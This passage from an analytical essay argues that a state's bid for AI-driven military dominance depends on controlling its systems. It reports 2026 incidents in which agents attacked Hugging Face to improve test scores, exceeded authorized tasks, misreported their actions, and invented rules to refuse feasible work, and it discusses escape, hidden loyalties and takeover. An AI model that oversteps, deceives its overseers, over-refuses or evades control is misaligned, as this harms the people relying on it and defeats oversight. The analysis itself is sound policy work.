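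Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make control an explicit condition of national advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a US national project that races to superintelligence. They accept that the government could use an ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage if the system were, "miraculously", aligned with its developer's intentions. They list seven ways in which the project could fail, in roughly chronological order:

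1. The US lead is too small.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project leads to war or sabotage.
4. Hardware or software limits stop progress.
5. The system is misaligned.
6. The ASI doesn't produce a decisive advantage, for instance because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Government fails, through an authoritarian power grab or because leaders are too worried about abuse to use the ASI.

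Any one of these would prevent the project from reaching its goals. Misalignment comes before the decisive advantage on the list because a project that has lost control of its ASI has no advantage to develop. According to Barnett and Scher, this could happen because alignment is too hard, or because the project hurried and failed at it even though it was easy.

They rate the risk of loss of control as high both for the national project and for the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little regulation, so the rating is no reason to prefer private development. They rate the risk as low only for a worldwide halt. The word "miraculously" reflects their view that loss of control is the default outcome of ASI built soon, and they mostly refer readers to other work for the argument. A reader who thinks alignment is likely to succeed could assign better odds and still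 accept the list, since the project would still depend on alignment.

### Five ways to lose control

The table shows who gains in five kinds of failure if the system is otherwise as powerful as the dominance claim supposes.

| Failure | Who gains | Against whom | The builder's bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open failure, caught early | The rival, which gains time | The builder | Delayed, and perhaps lost to the rival |
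| Open failure, caught too late | The system, and for a while any government that helps it | All other states, including the builder | Over |
| Hidden misalignment that looks like victory | The builder in appearance, the system in fact | Rivals at first, the builder later | Seems to succeed |
| Partial failure in some domains | The builder where control holds, the rival where it can exploit the gaps | Each other | Weaker, perhaps no longer decisive |
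| Two escaped systems that bargain | Both systems | Both governments | Over, for both states |

If a system fails openly, its operators may see it break its rules while they can still turn it off. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems already break rules knowingly, citing reports on the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Turning off a system close to superintelligence would delay its builder. If a lead of months matters as much as Aschenbrenner believes, a pause of months could give the rival the advantage.

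The rival would benefit only if it could control its own system, which might have the same fault as the builder's. A stolen copy of the builder's model almost certainly would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at the major AI laboratories assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those laboratories. Spies who copied a misaligned model might not find out if the builder later discovered that it was misaligned.

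People might catch even an open failure too late. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a system determined to thwart them only before it became superintelligent. The system might expect them to try, so the system and the people trying to stop it could each have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. If the system won, it would hold the advantage that the builder had wanted. The rival might welcome the failure of the builder's networks and armed forces, but if the dominance premise is right, the system could defeat the rival too.

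A government could still benefit for a time if the system escaped. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping system might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Gloor expects the system to choose governments with little to lose and much to gain. A government that accepted would have an advantage over every other state for as long as the system needed people to run factories and guard computers. It would have nothing left to bargain with once robots could do that work.

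A misaligned system might obey its operators for as long as obedience served its own goals. Winning a war for them might serve those goals well, since it would remove the rivals' armed forces and AI systems, which are among the few things that could threaten the system. The government would see its enemies disarmed and its orders carried out, as the dominance claim predicts, while the misalignment stayed hidden.

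The government would learn almost nothing from the victory about whether the system was aligned. If an aligned system and a deceptive one would both win the war when ordered to, winning doesn't change the odds of which one the government has. Testing the system beforehand might not settle the question either. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior, and Barnett and Scher say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to properly inspect such a system's motives.

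Success could also make the government careless. Rendall and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, where decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence could never fail. A victorious government would probably hand more of its economy and defense to the system that had helped it win. By the time the system escaped control, the government would depend on it more than ever and would have no strong foreign power to help it.

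A system might fail in only some domains. It might be reliable at breaking codes but unreliable at running a long military campaign. The state using it would then keep an advantage in intelligence but would have to leave the campaign to slower people or weaker machines. The severity of the harm depends heavily on where the system fails. If drones disobey, commanders can ground them, but if the system has been secretly sabotaging weapons research, every weapon that came out of that research is suspect.

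A partial failure could also give some power to the rival. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems with clever inputs. A rival that learned to do this to a military system might get it to ignore or misreport an attack. The rival would then gain an advantage over the builder even though the system had no hostile aims, especially if commanders had come to rely on it in a crisis.

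**Bargaining between two escaped systems.** If both the United States and China lost control, the two systems would have to deal with each other. In James Fearon's 1995 model of war, two sides usually do better to divide what they want than to fight over it, because fighting destroys some of it. They fight when they disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, and presumably it could help two AI systems do the same. The systems might then divide resources that the two governments had thought were theirs. If they failed to agree, people would be caught in a war that neither government had started or could stop.

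The winner is harder to predict if only one system has escaped and the other state still controls its own. The controlled system would be at a disadvantage whenever it had to wait for people. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether anyone could risk holding back if everyone else was fully unleashing superintelligence. A state with good control over its system would thus have a reason to give up some of that control. Rendall and colleagues add that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

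### Whether failure is likely, correctable or harmless

The evidence doesn't settle whether a loss of control is likely, though defenders of the dominance claim might reply that it isn't. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which suggests that most put the chance lower. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be nearly certain either way about whether misaligned power-seeking threatens human survival.

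If control will probably hold, failure is less likely and a bet on dominance is more attractive. But this doesn't show that a state could become dominant without control. Anyone who defends the claim of dominance this way already assumes that it depends on control.

If operators could correct a misaligned system, some failures that would otherwise be disasters would only cause delays. But correction takes time, and a state counting on a short lead may not have much. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would even detect misaligned AI before it was in charge. Slow progress would make detection and correction easier, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also make any state unlikely to gain a decisive advantage.

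The reply that a misaligned system would be too weak to matter is different, because it could be used to defend the dominance claim itself. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that an AI system would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. A system that saw none might never try, however bad its goals. But if a system is too weak to overpower its own state, it is hard to see how it could overpower all the others.

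Defenders of the dominance claim could reply that the system is decisive only in combination with its state, like an adviser who makes an army three times as effective but can do nothing without it. A state could then dominate its rivals with a system that could not overthrow it. The defenders would have to identify what the state contributes that the ASI couldn't obtain elsewhere, such as factories, soldiers or physical control of the computers. Robots would make much of that contribution unnecessary, as would a foreign government willing to supply the same things. Even if this defense succeeded, the system would have to cooperate well enough to be useful, so the state would still need to control it, though failure would be less dangerous.

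*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, an EA Forum post, accepts that the system would be powerful but draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents able to threaten one another often settle into arrangements other than subjugation or extermination. This is a good reason to doubt that misalignment must end in extinction, but it is less help to a state that wants to dominate, because a government that has to negotiate with its own AI system doesn't control it. The argument also depends on both sides being powerful, while the dominance claim assumes that whoever has the ASI is far stronger than everyone else.

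Fearon doubts that even ASI could disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, a controlled ASI wouldn't make its state dominant, and the argument that failure must be as severe as possible loses its premise. An escaped ASI could still do great damage without disarming any nuclear power. According to Perry World House, Fearon thinks AGI could put weapons of mass destruction in more hands and subvert social cohesion, and an escaped system might do both. A system with copies in many countries would also be hard to deter with missiles.

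Fearon also asks, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, how anyone can "constructively define" something that by hypothesis we cannot currently conceive of. They take him to be discounting the threat and reply that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair answer if Fearon means we can ignore superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think a loss of control is likely.

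Fearon's doubt that anyone can say anything useful about what a superintelligence would do applies to its benefits as much as to its dangers. If he is right, nobody can say that it would find submarines, shoot down missiles or obey a president. Fearon can accept this because he doesn't believe that AGI would make a state dominant. But an advocate of racing can't use his argument to dismiss loss of control while confidently predicting what an obedient superintelligence would do for its owner.

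## Whether military advantage needs full alignment or only controllable capability

Someone who believes the dominance claim can answer many of these worries by arguing that a state needs only controllable capability, in systems that it can direct, limit and stop. A superintelligence wouldn't have to share the state's values or even have the goal of helping it win. If controllable capability is enough, it is too strong to say that the dominance claim presupposes that alignment is solved.

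Armies have long got useful work out of people and animals that didn't share their aims, such as reluctant conscripts and guard dogs. Commanders rely on orders, supervision and the ability to replace whoever disobeys. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, allows for something similar with AI. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he fears that superintelligence will arrive before anyone can ensure that it is either aligned with human interests or subject to effective human oversight and control, wording that implies either would be enough.

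But commanders can control conscripts because they understand what the conscripts are doing and can overpower the few who rebel. These methods might fail on a system much more capable than the people in charge of it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare containing an AI that emerged from a runaway research loop to a group of three-year-olds trying to contain an adult.

A state therefore needs to know whether it can control a system capable enough to make it dominant. Let C be the capability of the strongest system it can control, and D the capability of the weakest system that would let it dominate. (Capability isn't really a single scale, but the simplification does little harm here.) Controllable capability is enough for dominance if C is at least as high as D. Solving alignment for superintelligence would raise C as high as anyone wanted, but a state could dominate without solving it if D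 turned out to be low enough.

### Beall's two races

Some people separate military advantage from superintelligence altogether. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States is in two AI races with China (Beall, 2025). The first is for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He considers it a familiar kind of contest between great powers and thinks America can win it. He says the second, toward superintelligence, "cannot be won – only survived", and describes it as a race of humanity against time and its own creation.

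On this view, an army can get stronger without anyone controlling a superintelligence. Beall wants to remove the bureaucracy that keeps AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, so that what took months or years takes days. He also wants to open a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, which might lead to a treaty if both sides could verify it.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk from the month before, Beall (2025) explained why he thinks nobody can win the second race. He said that with current technical understanding, the United States can't build advanced AI systems that it can reliably steer. He wants to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. So he believes C is low but still expects AI to bring a military advantage. These beliefs are consistent because the advantage he has in mind is an edge over China, well short of dominance. His argument supports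 the view that AI can strengthen a military before anyone solves alignment, but it doesn't support the dominance claim.

The two races are also hard to separate. In the talk, Beall lists cyberweapons as destructive as weapons of mass destruction, and overnight strikes in which thousands of autonomous drones kill a government's leaders. These sound like advantages sought in the military race. He then asks his audience to imagine a system with the same capabilities pursuing goals that nobody gave it, which is the danger he associates with the second race.

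The two races also use much the same chips, electricity and expertise, so the "deregulation and acceleration" that Beall recommends for the first would probably speed up the second too. He warns that conflating the races "invites catastrophe", but a treaty on superintelligence would have to define when a military system becomes too capable or too autonomous, and he doesn't propose a definition.

### What each superweapon requires

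That point is easier to look for one weapon at a time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues list "superweapons" that AI might make possible and divide the resulting advantages into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and could do as it liked with its rivals. Against a nuclear power, only a strategic monopoly amounts to the claimed dominance.

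They don't estimate how general or autonomous the AI behind each weapon would have to be. The last two columns of the table are rough guesses about what operating each weapon would require, and they don't cover the research needed to invent it.

| Possible superweapon | Tier | How general the AI must be | How much it must do without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure | Subnuclear | Fairly general, since targets differ widely | A lot |
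| Exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices | Subnuclear | Narrow | Very little |
| Next-generation drones | Subnuclear | Narrow | A fair amount, if the enemy jams communications |
| "Transparent ocean" that reveals submarines | Could erode nuclear deterrence | Narrow | Very little |
| Locating hardened mobile nuclear launchers | Could erode nuclear deterrence | Narrow | Very little |
| "Fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions | Could erode nuclear deterrence | General, since it must predict how people will reason | A fair amount |
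| Missile defense that stops a rival from striking back | Could erode nuclear deterrence | Narrow | Nearly everything, but only for minutes and in one task |

An AI program that detects submarines raises hardly any more questions about alignment than a sonar set does. It picks faint traces of a submarine out of sensor readings, which requires no planning, no internet access and no knowledge of anything except the sea. The navy can test the program on its own submarines, since it knows where they are.

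The program would have to be extremely accurate, though. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the program has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives to retaliate. A narrow, perfectly controllable tool could therefore give a navy a large advantage without giving its government a strategic monopoly.

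A missile defense has to be much more autonomous, since nobody can approve each shot when hundreds of warheads are minutes away. But like a sprinkler system, it does one thing in response to one kind of event, and engineers can limit the harm it does by limiting what they connect it to. They don't have to give it any aims beyond hitting missiles.

Missile defense has fallen short before. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War American effort to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which couldn't produce an impermeable defense despite heavy investment. Aschenbrenner expects a large enough number of interceptors to succeed, but building that many would require robot labor. Even if each interceptor used only narrow AI, a more general system would have to run the mines and factories needed to produce them.

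Cyber operations are harder to keep narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water plants, because operators often can't update the software and an attacker needs only one weakness. They cite Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as the kind of operation that has so far required highly skilled operatives or a state. A team like that could use AI to find weaknesses and still choose every target itself, which would keep people in control.

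The cyberweapon on the list would have to do more, because it would hit a whole country's infrastructure suddenly, and a bank, a dam and a hospital run very different equipment. Picking each target by hand would be too slow, so the attackers would want agents that could adapt to whatever they found, inside networks where their operators might be unable to see or reach them. Operators would then struggle to limit or stop the weapon. The skill that makes such agents valuable would also help them escape their own state's computers, as with Mitre's wonder weapon.

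Weapons research is the most important case, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence more as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" than as a weapon. A cautious state might let the system answer scientists' questions but not act in the world, and the scientists would decide what to build. Bengio agrees that whoever dictates a superintelligence's questions and goals would gain greater scientific and planning ability.

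This caution would slow the state down. To illustrate automated AI research, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, which is equivalent to a million researchers. If a thousand people supervised the copies, each would have to follow the work of a thousand researchers, and the same would be true if the copies were designing weapons. A state that insisted on understanding every result would lose most of the acceleration, which Aschenbrenner argues is the source of the military advantage.

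A state could save time by testing AI-designed weapons instead of checking the research behind them. For example, it could fire a missile on a range to see whether it hits its target. Testing is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but it is less good at catching a flaw that an AI system has deliberately hidden, and it doesn't work for strategies that a state can try only once.

Bengio also points out that AI's military value gives developers a strong incentive to build systems that not only answer questions but also plan and act. So the state that most wanted a military advantage would be under the most pressure to give up systems that only answer questions, which are the kind it could control best.

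### Narrow tools against a rival with frontier AI

If narrow tools could make a state dominant, D would be low and the reply would succeed. But the effect of a military tool depends on how the other side responds. Suppose one state has an excellent submarine detector and its rival has a general system at the frontier of AI research. The rival could use its system to design quieter submarines, to design decoys that produce the same traces, or to find a way to corrupt the detector's data. The detector can't redesign itself, so its owners would have to do it, while competing with a system that did research much faster than they could.

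The same would happen with defenses against drones and cyberattacks. Each time the rival changed its methods, the state with narrow tools would need new ones, and eventually it would want a general research system of its own. D therefore rises with the capability of the best system a rival can use.

To stay ahead of such a rival, a state might hand AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a possible path to a strategic monopoly, but they also think that if people start it at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They argue that the safeguards on today's systems are only partly reliable and that nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. They don't expect anyone to solve the problem permanently. They compare controlling such a process to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, and they want safeguards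 that change as the systems do.

If they are right, the systems most likely to exceed D are also the most likely to exceed C. A defender of the dominance claim can still dispute this in several ways.

A rival's frontier system would help the rival only if the rival could control it, since otherwise both states might lose to the system. A state that stopped at C might therefore have the strongest AI that anyone could actually use. This is a good reason not to panic when a rival gets ahead, but a poor basis for dominance, because the rival might take the risk and happen to keep control. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Even a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

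The defender might also point out that avoiding domination is easier than achieving it. A state with narrow tools and a few hidden submarines might deter a rival with far better AI. That seems plausible, and it is good news for states that worry about falling behind, but it raises D for every state, including the one that hopes to dominate.

The most promising reply is that dominance might come from systems between narrow tools and a runaway superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think automated AI research could let a state outpace its rivals and perhaps achieve technological dominance even if the improvements weren't explosive. The state might then control a series of general systems, each only somewhat better than the last, and build up its advantage over several years. Its rivals would have those years to respond, but if they couldn't, C would be high enough for dominance even though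 alignment remained unsolved for anything much more capable.

Nobody can measure D yet. The record of 2025 and 2026 does offer some evidence about C.

### Whether frontier systems stay within their limits

The AI systems of 2026 are much weaker than a superintelligence, so they should be easier to control than anything that could conquer the world. In September, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Controllable capability requires almost exactly these three abilities, and developers had trouble with all of them.

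**Keeping systems within limits.** The best-known failure is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. While taking a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents attacked the company to try to do better on the test. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behavior (OpenAI, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

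CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behavior had formed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

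The agents were skilled at the kind of work a military cyber command would want, but they used that skill on a target nobody had assigned. In a war, such agents might attack a neutral country's hospitals, or an enemy's nuclear command while the president was trying to keep the war conventional. A state that cared little about collateral damage could still gain something from them, but it could hardly use them to make precise threats.

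Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a September essay that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. This is a forecast, and he made it while arguing for slower development. But such a swarm would come close to the cyberweapon on the superweapons list, so if he is right, the first superweapon could arrive before anyone knows how to restrain it.

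Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the problem may be growing with capability. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set, did so in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway, sometimes even after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was off limits.

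The institute cautions that Astra may have acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, and that the tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The missing safeguards are a good reason not to apply the figure to the commercial product. They are a weaker reason to discount it for military use, because an army that wanted an AI to attack computers would probably have to remove any safeguard that made it refuse.

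Some failures had more to do with the operators. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which evaluators had mistakenly connected models to the internet. One model, Opus 4.7, reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. It may well have been trying to follow its instructions, but even then its operators failed to control which business it affected. A commander has the same problem when an obedient gunner shells the wrong village because of a bad map. An internal research model also compromised accounts unrelated to its task, though it then backed off.

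On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported, among other things, that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considers the cases significantly less severe than the earlier four and says they had minimal real-world impact.

On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, an attempt to make the system more controllable had an unintended effect.

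The problem extends to Chinese companies. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's AI agent ROME reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorization. By August 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was counting 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. It counts reported incidents, so wider use of AI and closer press attention could raise the number even if the systems hadn't changed.

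In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The inaccurate disclosure may be the more serious fault for an army, because commanders can correct a subordinate who exceeds his orders only if they know he has done so.

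According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and the company had to choose between making it persistent and keeping it from unauthorized actions.

Anthropic ran into the opposite problem with Mythos 5.2. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that when the company tested the model on open research problems, it stopped without running an experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. Edwin Arbus, a company representative, said that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it can do.

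A system that stops too early is much safer than one that attacks strangers, but it wouldn't compress a century of weapons research into a decade either. Anthropic found that it could reduce the early stops by changing the instructions and supporting software. A state would need a system that persists through difficult work and still stays within its orders, and in 2026 both companies were having trouble building one.

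People could still stop their systems, though they were sometimes slow to do so. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until July 19. On September 20, when a different OpenAI agent got past its restrictions during training, monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The second response was much faster, though the incidents are too different for a fair comparison.

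Two and a half hours might still be too long in a war. At 100 times human pace, a system could do 250 hours of human work in that time, or more than six working weeks. Those two and a half hours also begin only when someone notices a problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities.

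On the other hand, the companies have shown that they can pause work on their systems. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next generation of models from November to January, and perhaps longer, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He called this a precaution to improve security and alignment standards and said no incident had prompted it. People can evidently still decide whether to build the next system. That form of control matters a great deal, but it is little evidence of whether they could control the system once it was running.

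### Anthropic's low rating

The best evidence for controllability is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, which it can examine closely. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". That is compatible with the year's incidents, since a system can misbehave fairly often without doing anything catastrophic.

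Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in the cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Outside evidence on Anthropic's models is mixed too. In August the UK institute recorded 19 actions in which models manipulated people (social engineering) to achieve their goals, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

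METR reviewed the reasoning behind the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR therefore checked the company's argument and didn't test the models as part of this review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

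The argument also depends partly on what the models can't do. In its misalignment section, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that people would probably be able to mitigate much of the potential harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that the relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

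A system that could disarm a great power would almost certainly have strong covert capabilities, so Anthropic couldn't make the same argument about it. The company's other findings suggest that such a system is still far off. It judges that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it finds no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. The rating is therefore reasonable evidence that C is at least as high as Opus 5.5, but a state with Opus 5.5 couldn't automate its weapons research, let alone dominate the world.

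Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A state might not need a full solution, but it would need a rating like Anthropic's for a system capable enough to defeat its rivals, and the argument for that rating couldn't rely on the system being weak.

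## Whether the system would answer to the government or to its developers

The dominance claim assumes that a system people can control would obey the state. In 2026 the people who train and run frontier AI systems work for private companies. Under a government project they would work for a handful of officials. Either group might keep the system for itself, and better control wouldn't prevent that, because a system that follows every instruction would also follow instructions from people who had seized it.

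*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) sorts claims about AGI's geopolitical effects into two themes: shifts in economic growth and military capability, and shifts of power to individuals or to AI systems themselves. People who argue for dominance usually discuss only the first, but a government can't use an economic or military advantage that someone else inside the country has already taken.

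### Three ways to take command

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

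A president or general who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. The hard-liners' coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. A leader with loyal AI soldiers and administrators wouldn't have to persuade anyone. To get such a workforce, the leader would need lawful authority over the army or the bureaucracy, AI good enough to replace the people in it, and a say in whose orders the AI puts first.

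The state would probably notice its army being replaced, because the change would show up in budgets and on bases. But each step would look like ordinary modernization, and the official with the most authority to object would be the one responsible for the replacement. Legislators would have to ask specifically whose orders the systems follow when a commander's orders conflict with the law.

A leader who seized power in a coup would inherit the country's advantage over foreign rivals more or less intact, because the army, the factories and the AI would still be in place. A rival would be in as much danger as under the lawful government, and perhaps in more if the leader had got rid of the people who used to advise caution. The rival's best chance would come during the coup, if loyal units fought back and the country's forces were busy fighting each other.

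Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots with hidden loyalties, which pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. The plotter would need access to the system's training and a way to hide the loyalty from everyone who tests it. The plotter would more likely work for the developer than for the government, and might need few accomplices if AI did most of the research. If the system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

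The state might not notice a system's hidden loyalty, because to its testers the system would look just like a misaligned one that obeys only while obedience suits it. In a July 2026 hearing, government lawyers themselves argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to WKNO's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

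The government has the advantage abroad until the plotter acts, because the system fights its wars when told to, but after that the advantage passes to the plotter. The system could also be secretly loyal to a foreign government that had recruited an engineer, in which case the builder would have paid for its rival's superintelligence. Even discovering the loyalty early would set the government back, since it would have to withdraw every system that shared the same training.

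**Exclusive access.** A group with a long enough lead might build up enough power to stage a coup just by using its exclusive system for weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. Developers already have models that the public can't use, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved for safety reasons. An executive with worse motives could hold a model back in the same way. Officials would see the chip orders and electricity use without knowing what the model was working on. In a classified government project, even fewer outsiders would be entitled to ask about its work.

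A company that gained the advantage this way would differ from other great powers, because it would have no nuclear weapons of its own and its data centers would sit inside a state that could cut off their electricity. It would have to take over that state or reach an agreement with it. It might also sell its services to several governments, in which case the country where it is headquartered might gain no more than the others.

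### Why a usurper needs control too

All three routes assume that the system obeys the plotter. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an executive can't make it loyal to himself, just as a president can't make it loyal to the Constitution, and someone who tries to install a hidden loyalty may end up with a system loyal to nobody. Capture is therefore mainly a danger if work on control goes well. Progress on intent alignment makes the system more likely to obey its operators, but it also increases what a disloyal operator stands to gain.

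In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, since the AI systems would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked. The commenter also thinks an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust them with the takeover and couldn't easily have people supervise them.

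The danger is easier to accept than the reassurance, because a system that hands power to the plotter during a coup may only be waiting for a better opportunity to seize it. By then, the plotter will have removed many of the people who could have stopped the system.

### A monopoly abroad and a ruler at home

Americans who want to win a race to superintelligence often say they want to keep authoritarian governments from dominating the world. Katzke and Futerman share that aim but argue that winning could defeat it. Control of the superintelligence would rest with one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Whoever held it would have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over other states, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

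A race would make this worse because it requires speed and secrecy. The public would have no say in how the system was built, and there would be little time for political oversight. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that democratic institutions could restrain such a large source of power at all. If those institutions couldn't, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

A technology that gives a leader power abroad does not necessarily give that leader power at home. American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 but could not use them to rule Americans, because a nuclear weapon cannot arrest a judge or run a tax office. A superintelligence would give a president that power only if it could do such jobs. A system that could only hunt submarines would add little to a president's power over Congress. The superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes could do these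 jobs, since he expects AI and robots to replace most human labor.

The argument's conclusion is that the country would have lost what it raced to protect. This is more an objection to wanting dominance than to expecting it, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence might still dominate other countries thoroughly.

### Laboratories that rival states

Private firms already lead in building the technology. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' program on digital and cyberspace policy, describes the frontier laboratories as indispensable partners for states and as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. He contrasts them with the government-funded research behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while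 private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' lead because it leaves out military research and counts private spending of every kind.

The laboratories' knowledge may matter more than their money. Segal points out that they understand what they are building better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise a government. In a dispute over taxes or regulation, a company could cut a weaker state off from its models. He thinks laboratories that achieved superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

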